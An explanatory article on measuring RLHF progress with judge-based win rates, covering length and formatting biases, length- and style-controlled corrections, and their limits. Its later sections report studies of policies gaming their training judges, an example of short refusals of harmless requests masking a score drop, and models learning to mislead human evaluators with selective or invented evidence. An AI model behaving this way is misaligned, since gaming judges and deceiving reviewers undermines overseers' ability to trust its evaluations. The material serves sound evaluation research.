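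The three judges in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did. A policy that became more flattering could therefore gain more in win rate than in reward, so win rate is not always the stricter check.

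### Formatting and tone

Formatting, like length, can raise both reward and win rate. Zhang and colleagues collected answers containing a feature such as bold text or a list, removed the feature, and had a judge and several reward models compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature. A model unaffected by the feature would choose each version about half the time.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | FsfairX (reward model) | OffsetBias (reward model) |
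|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Links | 87.3% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 59.5% | 30.5% |

The judge and both reward models favored bold text, lists and links, so a policy could use any of these to raise its reward and win rate together. Their preferences differed on emojis. Training against FsfairX would discourage emojis, and GPT-4 Turbo might then score the policy lower for omitting them. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, had a weaker preference for bold text but a stronger one for lists.

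Very few examples can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on data without any answers containing bold text or lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. After they added pairs favoring lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, it did so 77.5% of the time. The same amount of data favoring bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. They then used a reward model with both biases to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Bold text and lists were more common after PPO than in the SFT model's answers or after offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PPO repeatedly generating and scoring new answers, which gives the policy more chances to find what the reward model scores highly.

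Whether the judge is wrong to prefer formatted answers depends on the readers. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had a list. Their own annotators also liked lists, and the reward models' preferences differed from theirs in only about 15% of those pairs. Soumik found a much larger gap between people and judges. Two annotators preferred markdown, the markup that produces headers, lists and bold text, in 57% of pairs on average, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97%. Soumik's human sample has only 30 pairs, so the true human figure could be well above 57%. The product also matters because an application that doesn't render markdown will show asterisks instead of bold text.

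A confident tone also raises reward. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the unhedged one, although the hedged one would serve a user better.

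### Current reward models and judges

Developers have reduced length bias in newer reward models, and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein and colleagues used math problems with three answers each: a concise correct one, a wrong one of about the same length, and a correct one that a language model had expanded from about 170 words to almost 480. An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct answer was verbose. Several of the four newer reward models chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose, sometimes preferring the short wrong one.

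In a separate test on everyday instructions and requests, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models. In Singhal's experiment it was between 0.55 and 0.72. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the prompts and policies differ. If a reward model penalizes length, the policy may learn to write less, and a judge that favors long answers would understate the improvement.

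The evidence on judges conflicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, too small to distinguish from zero with that many pairs. Five of those judges also appear in Soumik's study:

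| Judge | Prefers markdown to plain prose (Soumik) | Prefers the padded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 70% | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 62% | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 44% | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 72% | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 48% | 0.003 |

With 50 pairs, a preference between about 36% and 64% could be chance, so only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B show a clear preference for padding. Norman and colleagues found no sign of a length bias in either model, possibly because the two tests measure different things. Ordinary answers differ in both length and quality, and if longer answers are often better, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. A value near zero might therefore mean that length doesn't affect the judge, or that a bias against length offsets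 the real advantages of longer answers. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions, and another could produce different results.

Soumik's padded pairs are closer to what happens in RLHF, where one answer can become more than twice as long as the other. But the pairs are few and artificial, and none of the five judges is a current frontier model. The markdown results are more convincing because four judges from three companies show a strong formatting preference. A developer who checks only for length could miss this preference.

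The developer can measure these preferences before training starts. A language model can write three new versions of about 200 of the SFT model's answers, one longer, one with more formatting and one in a more confident tone, without changing what the answers claim. The developer reads a sample to confirm that the content is the same, then has the reward model and the judge compare each rewrite with the original. Any feature that both prefer can inflate both curves, so the developer should record how often it appears at each checkpoint.

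The results also suggest roughly how large the inflation could be. Suppose a checkpoint uses markdown in 30% of its answers where the reference uses plain prose, and the two sets of answers are otherwise equally good. If the judge prefers markdown in 88% of such pairs, the checkpoint's win rate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 88% = 61.4%. The win rate falls to 51.5% if the judge prefers markdown in 55% of them.

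## Computing a length-controlled win rate

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the checkpoint's answers if they were as long as the reference's. Dubois and colleagues estimate the effect of length with a regression on the verdicts, because cutting or padding the answers to equal length would change their content.

### The regression

The regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers model m's answer z_m to the reference's answer z_b on prompt x:

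$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the model's general advantage over the reference.
- The length term depends on the difference in length, divided by s, the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length has less effect.
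- In the instruction term, γ_x measures how difficult prompt x is for the reference, and ψ_m − ψ_b how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts:

$$W_{\mathrm{LC}} = 100\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

In one example pair, the model term is 0.1, the length coefficient is 0.8 and there is no instruction term. If the checkpoint's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the predicted preference is σ(0.1 + 0.61) = 67%. If the two answers are equally long, the length term is zero and the predicted preference is σ(0.1) = 52.5%.

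| Checkpoint's answer | Length term | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | −0.61 | 37.5% |
| Same length | 0 | 52.5% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.61 | 67.0% |
| Three standard deviations longer | 0.80 | 71.0% |

The formula divides the length difference by s but doesn't subtract the average difference. Many library functions for standardizing data do both. Using one of them would make the length term zero at the average length difference instead of at equal length, and the length-controlled win rate would keep most of the length effect.

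The length-controlled win rate keeps the symmetry of a raw win rate, because every term is zero when a model is compared with itself and changes sign when the two sides swap.

Dubois and colleagues fitted the regression to AlpacaEval's leaderboard, with more than 120 models and 805 instructions. They first fitted it to all the models together to estimate how difficult each instruction was. They then held those estimates fixed and fitted the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a model wouldn't change the earlier scores.

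### How well it worked in 2024

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo and several other models for concise and detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo was also the reference.

| Model | Raw: concise, standard, detailed | Length-controlled: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |
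| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |

The correction removed almost all of the variation for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 2.1, the range fell only from 15.2 points to 12.1. Some of the remaining difference may be a real difference in quality, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

The correction also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for an improvement was moderate, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07.

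Other comparisons were less favorable to the length-controlled rate. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.908 for length-controlled AlpacaEval on 20 top models, compared with 0.941 for LMSYS's own benchmark, Arena-Hard. *WildBench* (2024), which introduced another competing benchmark, used Arena's ranking of 14 models on difficult English prompts. The raw AlpacaEval win rate had a rank correlation of 0.960 with that ranking, and the length-controlled rate had 0.924. With so few models, a handful of changed positions could explain the difference.

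All these correlations measure how well a benchmark ranks models from many developers. Checkpoints from one run differ much less in quality, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the method can find the best checkpoint.

### AlpacaEval and its successors today

AlpacaEval is now mainly of historical interest as a leaderboard. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, its last official snapshot is from December 27, 2024, and includes none of the frontier models released in 2026. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 is both the judge and the reference, and the leaderboard page carries a warning that the judge may favor models fine-tuned on its outputs.

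Small models have also reached surprisingly high length-controlled win rates, sometimes despite weaker results on other tasks. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata et al., 2024) used preference training to raise an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 22.9% to 51.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. Another preference-trained version of the same model scored 44.7%, ten points above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but *WildBench* ranked the larger model higher.

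A newer version of Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, judged by GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. It can correct for formatting as well as length. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, still publishes style-controlled rankings of text models. After andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing from the published data, a maintainer added it.

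### Applying the correction to a training run

Dubois and colleagues suggested using their correction in RLHF but left this to future work. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) tested a related idea on reward models, correcting their scores for length without retraining them. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, improved for nearly all of the 33 models it mainly studied. Neither paper tests a length-controlled win rate across the checkpoints of one run, so the choices below rest on statistical reasoning rather than published results.

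The original method estimates each instruction's difficulty from the whole leaderboard. Its 128 models and 805 instructions give 103,040 verdicts for 1,189 coefficients, or about 87 per coefficient. A training run with ten checkpoints and 500 prompts gives 5,000 verdicts for 530 coefficients, or about nine per coefficient. The ten verdicts on a prompt are also closely related, because neighboring checkpoints write similar answers.

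The developer could drop the instruction term, which leaves a simple regression but can confound length with the type of prompt. Suppose the policy now writes much better and much longer answers to creative writing prompts, while its programming answers have hardly changed in quality or length. The regression would attribute some of the improvement in creative writing to length and remove it.

Fitting the instruction term across the run's checkpoints reduces this problem but creates two others. If the checkpoints win every comparison on a prompt, an unpenalized regression pushes that prompt's coefficient toward infinity. Each checkpoint also supplies a tenth of the data used to estimate prompt difficulties, so its random errors can influence its own correction. The developer would need to penalize large coefficients and correct each checkpoint using difficulties estimated from the other nine.

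As a practical compromise, the developer can replace the 500 individual difficulties with a few prompt categories, such as writing, factual questions and programming, then fit the full instruction term as a check. If the two versions give clearly different win rates, the data don't support a precise correction.

The length coefficient can be fitted separately for each checkpoint, as in the original method, or shared across the run. A separate coefficient allows for changes in how the judge responds to length, but it becomes imprecise as the answers get longer. The table gives approximate standard errors for one checkpoint with 500 prompts, a win rate near 50%, normally distributed length differences and no instruction term.

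| Average length difference | Pairs in which the checkpoint's answer is longer | Standard error of the corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.2 points |
| One standard deviation | 84% | 3.3 points |
| Two standard deviations | 98% | 8.0 points |

With a shared coefficient, the early checkpoints help estimate the length correction for the late ones. If the average length difference rises steadily from zero to two standard deviations over ten checkpoints, the last checkpoint's standard error falls from 8.0 points to about 2.6. This assumes independent verdicts, so the real benefit is smaller. It also assumes the judge responds to length the same way throughout the run. If early answers get longer by adding useful details and late ones by repeating themselves, the shared coefficient will overstate how much length helped the late checkpoints.

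A shared coefficient also needs a shared s. If each checkpoint had its own s, the same 150 extra tokens would count as 1.5 standard deviations where s is 100 and 0.75 where s is 200. With φ at 0.8, the length term would be 0.72 at the first checkpoint and 0.51 at the second.

The following Python code fits a shared coefficient without categories and calculates standard errors by prompt.

```python
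import numpy as np
import statsmodels.api as sm

# One row per checkpoint and prompt, with both orders averaged.
# score: the checkpoint's score, from 0 to 1
# step:  checkpoint number, from 0 to K - 1
# diff:  checkpoint's tokens minus the reference's tokens
length = np.tanh(diff / diff.std())
X = np.column_stack([np.eye(K)[step], length])
fit = sm.GLM(score, X, family=sm.families.Binomial()).fit(
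    cov_type="cluster", cov_kwds={"groups": prompt_id})
controlled = 100 / (1 + np.exp(-fit.params[:K]))
```

A developer who adds categories should set only the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the prompts. To compare two checkpoints, the developer can use the paired bootstrap, refitting the regression on each new sample.

The rewriting test that measures the judge's preference for padding gives a separate estimate of φ. If the judge prefers the longer version in 63% of pairs with the same content and a length difference of one standard deviation, φ is about ln(0.63/0.37)/tanh(1) = 0.70. This estimate separates the effect of length from that of quality, but a language model's padding may not resemble the text that the policy has learned to add.

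### Simpler corrections

The developer can calculate a length-balanced win rate without regression by averaging two win rates, one for pairs in which the checkpoint's answer is longer and one for pairs in which it is shorter. If the checkpoint wins 66% of 300 comparisons in which its answer is longer and 42% of 100 in which it is shorter, its raw win rate is (198 + 42)/400 = 60% and its length-balanced win rate is (66% + 42%)/2 = 54%.

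Balancing gives the smaller group half the weight, whatever its size, so the standard error grows as that group shrinks. It is 2.8 points in this example, but would be about 5.7 points if only 20 of the 400 answers were shorter. The length gaps in the two groups may also differ in size. If the longer answers average 200 extra tokens and the shorter ones are only 20 tokens shorter, the balanced win rate still favors the checkpoint.

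A length-normalized win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues got their best results with a logistic function. One version, scaled so that equal lengths leave the score unchanged, is

$$W_{\mathrm{LN}} = \frac{W}{2\,\sigma(\bar d/\tau)}$$

where d̄ is the average difference in length and τ sets the strength of the correction. With d̄/τ at 0.2, a raw win rate of 60% becomes 54.6%. Seen from the other side, 40% becomes 44.4%, so the two rates no longer sum to 100%. A checkpoint with shorter answers and a raw win rate of 95% would get 105.5%.

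Dubois and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval. Sensitivity to verbosity is the relative variation in the score when a model is told to be concise or detailed. The last column lists the gain from truncating GPT-4's weaker answers.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity | Gain from cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
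| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The balanced rate is easy to exploit because a few good answers can make up one of the two groups. A policy is unlikely to learn to do this by accident during training, so when few answers are shorter, the large standard errors are a more practical reason to avoid the method.

*WildBench* has its judge label each win as slight or clear, and counts a slight win as a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer. Suppose a checkpoint wins 300 of 500 comparisons and the reference wins the other 200. If the rule turns 80 of the checkpoint's wins and 10 of the reference's into ties, the checkpoint has 220 wins, 190 losses and 90 ties. With each tie counted as half a win, its win rate falls from 60% to 53%.

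The paper recommends K = 500, which gave the highest correlation with Arena's scores of the several values tested. Averaged over three reference models, the rule raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.976.

The rule can also overcorrect. Suppose an unbiased judge finds the two sides equally good, half of all wins are slight, and every checkpoint answer is 600 characters longer than the reference's. Of 500 comparisons, the checkpoint keeps 125 clear wins, and its 125 slight wins become ties, which count as half a win each. The reference keeps all 250 wins because its answers are shorter. The checkpoint's win rate falls from 50% to (125 + 62.5)/500 = 37.5%, which looks like a serious decline.

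### Style control

Style control adds formatting to the regression. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied it to users' votes, in a post that first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They started from the Bradley–Terry regression that produces Arena's scores and added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, they divide the difference between the answers by their sum:

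$$z_{\mathrm{length}} = \frac{\mathrm{len}_A-\mathrm{len}_B}{\mathrm{len}_A+\mathrm{len}_B}$$

This gives a 20-token difference more weight when the answers are short. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

In a win-rate check, the developer fits all the style terms together and sets them all to zero. Suppose the model term is 0.1, and the coefficients are 1.2 for length, 0.3 for bold text and 0.2 for lists. The checkpoint's answer has 390 tokens, six bold phrases and three lists, while the reference's has 260 tokens, two bold phrases and one list. Using the same ratio for every feature gives:

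| Term | Difference divided by sum | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model | | 0.10 |
| Length | 130/650 = 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Bold text | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Lists | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.59 |

The predicted preference is σ(0.59) = 64%. Correcting for length alone lowers it to 59%, and correcting for all three features lowers it to 52.5%. If neither answer contains a feature, the ratio is 0/0, and the developer should set it to zero.

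On Arena, style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most frontier models and raised the rankings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Length had the largest effect, and formatting had a much smaller one. Those coefficients were estimated from human votes, and many judge models prefer markdown much more strongly than human voters do, so a developer should estimate the coefficients from the judge's own verdicts. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so the individual coefficients can be unstable even when the total correction is reasonably precise.

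LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control to emojis and to the answer's sentiment, on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also includes style control. Developers can start from LMArena's open-source package *Arena-Rank*, whose example notebooks include a style-controlled leaderboard.

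Every added feature needs enough variation in the data. With 500 prompts, a run may support only length and one combined measure of formatting. The judge can also favor a policy's outputs for traits that none of these features measure.

### When the lengths don't overlap

The regression can estimate a checkpoint's win rate at equal length only if some of the checkpoint's answers are about as long as the reference's. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it holds.

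D'Oosterlinck and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on answers from a stronger model. The fine-tuned model's answers became 1,883 characters longer on average, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points. Its best checkpoint improved by only 2.5 points on MixEval-Hard, a test with known correct answers, so they suspect that the length-controlled rate was inaccurate. The evidence is at best suggestive, because the two benchmarks measure different skills and the same run gained 5.1 points on another version of MixEval-Hard.

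An invented example shows why the correction fails without overlap. Suppose all of a checkpoint's answers are between 1.5 and 3 standard deviations longer than the reference's, so that tanh varies only from 0.91 to 0.99. Two very different regressions fit such data almost equally well:

| Model term | Length coefficient | Predicted win rate at the observed lengths | Predicted win rate at equal length |
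|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 70% to 71% | 52.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 70% to 71% | 62.2% |

The judge's verdicts can't show whether the checkpoint is barely or much better than the reference. Penalizing the length coefficient would favor the higher estimate and produce a narrow interval that could hide this uncertainty.

The developer should therefore plot the lengths of the policy's and the reference's answers at each checkpoint and record the share of prompts on which the policy's answer is no longer than the reference's. If that share is 5%, a set of 500 prompts has only 25 such pairs, and the length-controlled win rate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the length effect.

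D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the model for shorter or longer answers when its answers don't overlap in length with the reference answers. For example, the developer could ask a late checkpoint to answer in about 250 words and compare the results with reference answers of that length. The checkpoint may behave differently under this extra instruction than it normally does, but the comparison uses real answers instead of an extrapolation.

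### When short answers are failures

The regression can also overestimate the win rate of a model whose bad answers are short. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the reference's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Nearly all the losses came from very short answers, so an unpenalized regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

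The remedy is a weak penalty on the length coefficient, which makes the regression attribute poor performance to the model first. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% without noticeably changing the scores of ordinary models, but 12.2% is still more than three times the raw win rate.

A training run can produce the same pattern without manipulation. Suppose a checkpoint refuses 100 of 500 harmless requests in a single sentence and wins 5% of those comparisons. Its other 400 answers are about as long as the reference's and win 55%. The raw win rate is (5 + 220)/500 = 45%. An unpenalized correction could bring it close to 55%, hiding the refusals. The developer should report refusals and unfinished answers separately, and compare the raw and corrected win rates on the rest.

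A stronger penalty leaves more of the judge's length bias in the result, so it isn't always safer. A setting that suits a whole leaderboard may be too strong for a few hundred verdicts. The developer can test a setting on the initial policy by asking it for one set of concise answers and one set of detailed answers. A good correction should bring the two sets' win rates closer without raising the score of answers that are too short to be useful.

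### When the extra length is useful

Setting the length term to zero removes everything associated with length, including real improvements. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena's sentiment control has the same limitation, since positive sentiment may go together with quality.

Suppose a checkpoint adds an explanation that users value. The extra content raises the log-odds of a win by 0.3, and the judge's bias toward length raises them by another 0.2, so the raw win rate is σ(0.5) = 62%. The true win rate, without that bias, is σ(0.3) = 57%. If the regression attributes the whole 0.5 to length, the corrected win rate is 50%, which is too low.

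When the judge overrates length but the added text is useful on average, the true win rate often lies between the raw and corrected figures. If both figures exceed 50%, the conclusion that the checkpoint beats the reference doesn't depend on how much the extra length is worth. If they fall on opposite sides of 50%, the conclusion depends on whether users want the extra text.

Human labels can narrow the range. In principle, the developer could fit the same regression to people's choices and subtract only the difference between the judge's length coefficient and theirs. In the example, this would remove 0.2 instead of 0.5. But with 200 labels, the margin of error on the human coefficient would be about 0.5, larger than the effect. With that few labels, it is more practical to have people compare answers from the late checkpoint that differ mainly in the added text, and judge directly whether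 that text helps.

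## Failures that length control does not catch

Even after length control and style control, a judge can prefer an answer that is useless to the person who asked.

### Answers that win over a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO, using small fine-tuned language models, called training judges here, in place of a conventional reward model. A much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the training judges learned to predict those scores. The policies started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B and trained for up to 1,200 steps. At successive steps, gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

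Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning first showed ordinary reward over-optimization. Most eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, while their score from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger training judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall and raised the peak but didn't prevent the fall. A KL penalty, tried at four strengths with the largest judge, didn't prevent it either. A developer who checked the checkpoints with gpt-oss-120b would have seen the decline.

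Other training judges reasoned before scoring. They learned to do so through distillation, in which they imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and then reinforcement learning. With distilled judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policy's score from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so the last checkpoints looked best.

The researchers read 100 answers from a late Llama checkpoint. The policy consistently used one strategy that the judge favored but that didn't give users what they had asked for. The judge's instructions already included marking down answers written to win a high score, and rewording them several times didn't help.

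The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. Liu and colleagues ran two of the Llama policies on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. One policy had been trained with a judge that scored single answers, and the other with a judge that compared pairs. Their table also includes Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's o3.

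| Model | Creative writing, raw | Creative writing, style control | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.3% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, pairwise training judge | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.2% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B, scoring training judge | 85.6% | 89.6% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Nemotron 70B | 31.8% | 36.4% | 8.7% | 8.2% |

Style control lowered the pairwise-trained policy's scores by 8 to 11 points but left it almost level with o3, and it raised the other policy's scores by 4 to 5 points. The pairwise-trained policy's strategy didn't depend mainly on length or markdown, so correcting for them couldn't remove its advantage.

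The scores alone were reason for suspicion, because an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to match o3 on difficult prompts when a related model almost nine times its size wins only 8% of the time. A developer who sees a jump like this should read the answers before trusting it.

The training judges' accuracy doesn't explain why gpt-oss-120b detected some failures and missed others. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning, but with a rubric for each prompt, agreed with gpt-oss-120b at 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Policies trained with that judge visibly declined, while those trained with the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge appeared to keep improving, even though its agreement was only 0.86. Policies also visibly declined when their training judges had learned to reason without imitating gpt-oss-120b.

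A plausible explanation is that distillation passed on the larger model's weaknesses. A policy that learned to exploit the training judge could then exploit gpt-oss-120b in the same way. Distilling a reward model from the judge may therefore remove the independence that makes the win-rate check useful.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another family would have made the same mistake. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 because its results were easier to reproduce. A second judge from another company could score the same answers as an inexpensive way to look for this failure. In this experiment, reading the answers revealed it.

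### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Penalizing length during training can also do harm. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used a length penalty that shortened a policy's answers but made it less accurate on trivia questions. They argue that such a penalty may push the policy toward another feature that the reward model scores too highly, a failure they call reward bias substitution.

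Llama 3.2 3B was trained with GRPO in twelve runs of 600 steps each, using UltraFeedback prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. A length penalty subtracted λ from each answer's reward for every 100 tokens. The runs tested λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, an answer 34 tokens shorter than another loses 2.7 fewer points of reward to the penalty.

After training, the policies answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with no answer choices. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also stated how likely the answer was to be correct.

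| | Initial policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error, in points | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

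Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over ten groups of answers sorted by stated confidence. The last row is the probability that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Without the length penalty, RLHF left accuracy and calibration almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have called the run with the penalty a success. TriviaQA shows the loss of accuracy, and the calibration test shows that the policy's confidence didn't fall to match.

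The evidence that the policy shifted toward confidence is weaker. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Only 4 of those 19 points came from higher confidence, and the other 15 from lower accuracy. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 were at or near the limit of statistical significance. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't test whether confident answers earned more reward in these runs. They infer it from other studies, in which reward models gave hedged answers lower scores. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words.

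They didn't report a win rate for these runs, so we can't tell whether a judge would have noticed the decline. A win rate can catch some failures of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues describe another team's experiment in which the GPT-4 win rate of policies trained with a length penalty still fell late in training. The remaining problem was that the policies refused too often.

### Why fixed evaluation data can miss the damage

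Developers often test a correction to a reward model on stored answers whose quality they already know. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from stored answers alone can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known.

Their proof uses an artificial example in which each answer has three features that here stand for length, confidence and quality. The learned reward adds up all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the stored answers but may be correlated in the answers a policy writes, and the correlations differ from one initial policy to another.

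If the features are normally distributed with variance 1, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β shifts each feature's average by an amount that depends on these correlations. Removing length from the reward changes the averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

where ρ_LC is the correlation between length and confidence in the initial policy's answers, and ρ_LQ is the correlation between length and quality. With β = 1, four initial policies give four different outcomes:

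| ρ_LC | ρ_LQ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same stored answers and the same two versions of the reward, so any benchmark calculated from them gives the same result in each case. The outcomes differ because the policies write different answers. The paper defines substitution broadly, as any change in another irrelevant feature. This includes the fall in confidence in the third row, which few developers would call a new bias.

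A win rate partly avoids this problem because the judge compares new answers from each checkpoint. If the judge's verdicts track quality, the win rate can separate the first two rows from the last two, but not the first from the second, because quality improves equally in both. Telling those two apart also requires measuring the other features at each checkpoint, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome if true quality is known and the list of features is complete. In a real run, the judge only estimates quality and the list is never complete.

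The same gap appears with real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues applied the *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* method to five of them, and the average correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.32 to 0.04. They then used the corrected models to choose the best of several answers to each prompt. For two of the five, the corrected model's choices had length-controlled win rates of 48.7% and 48.2% against the uncorrected model's choices. These losses are small but statistically significant, and they could not be detected from the correlation alone.

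### Convincing but wrong answers

A person who is short of time can make the same kind of mistake as a judge model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether each came from before or after RLHF.

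Across three experiments, the share of outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. People also missed more errors. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterward. With a different reward model, the figures were 47% and 70%. The trained models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

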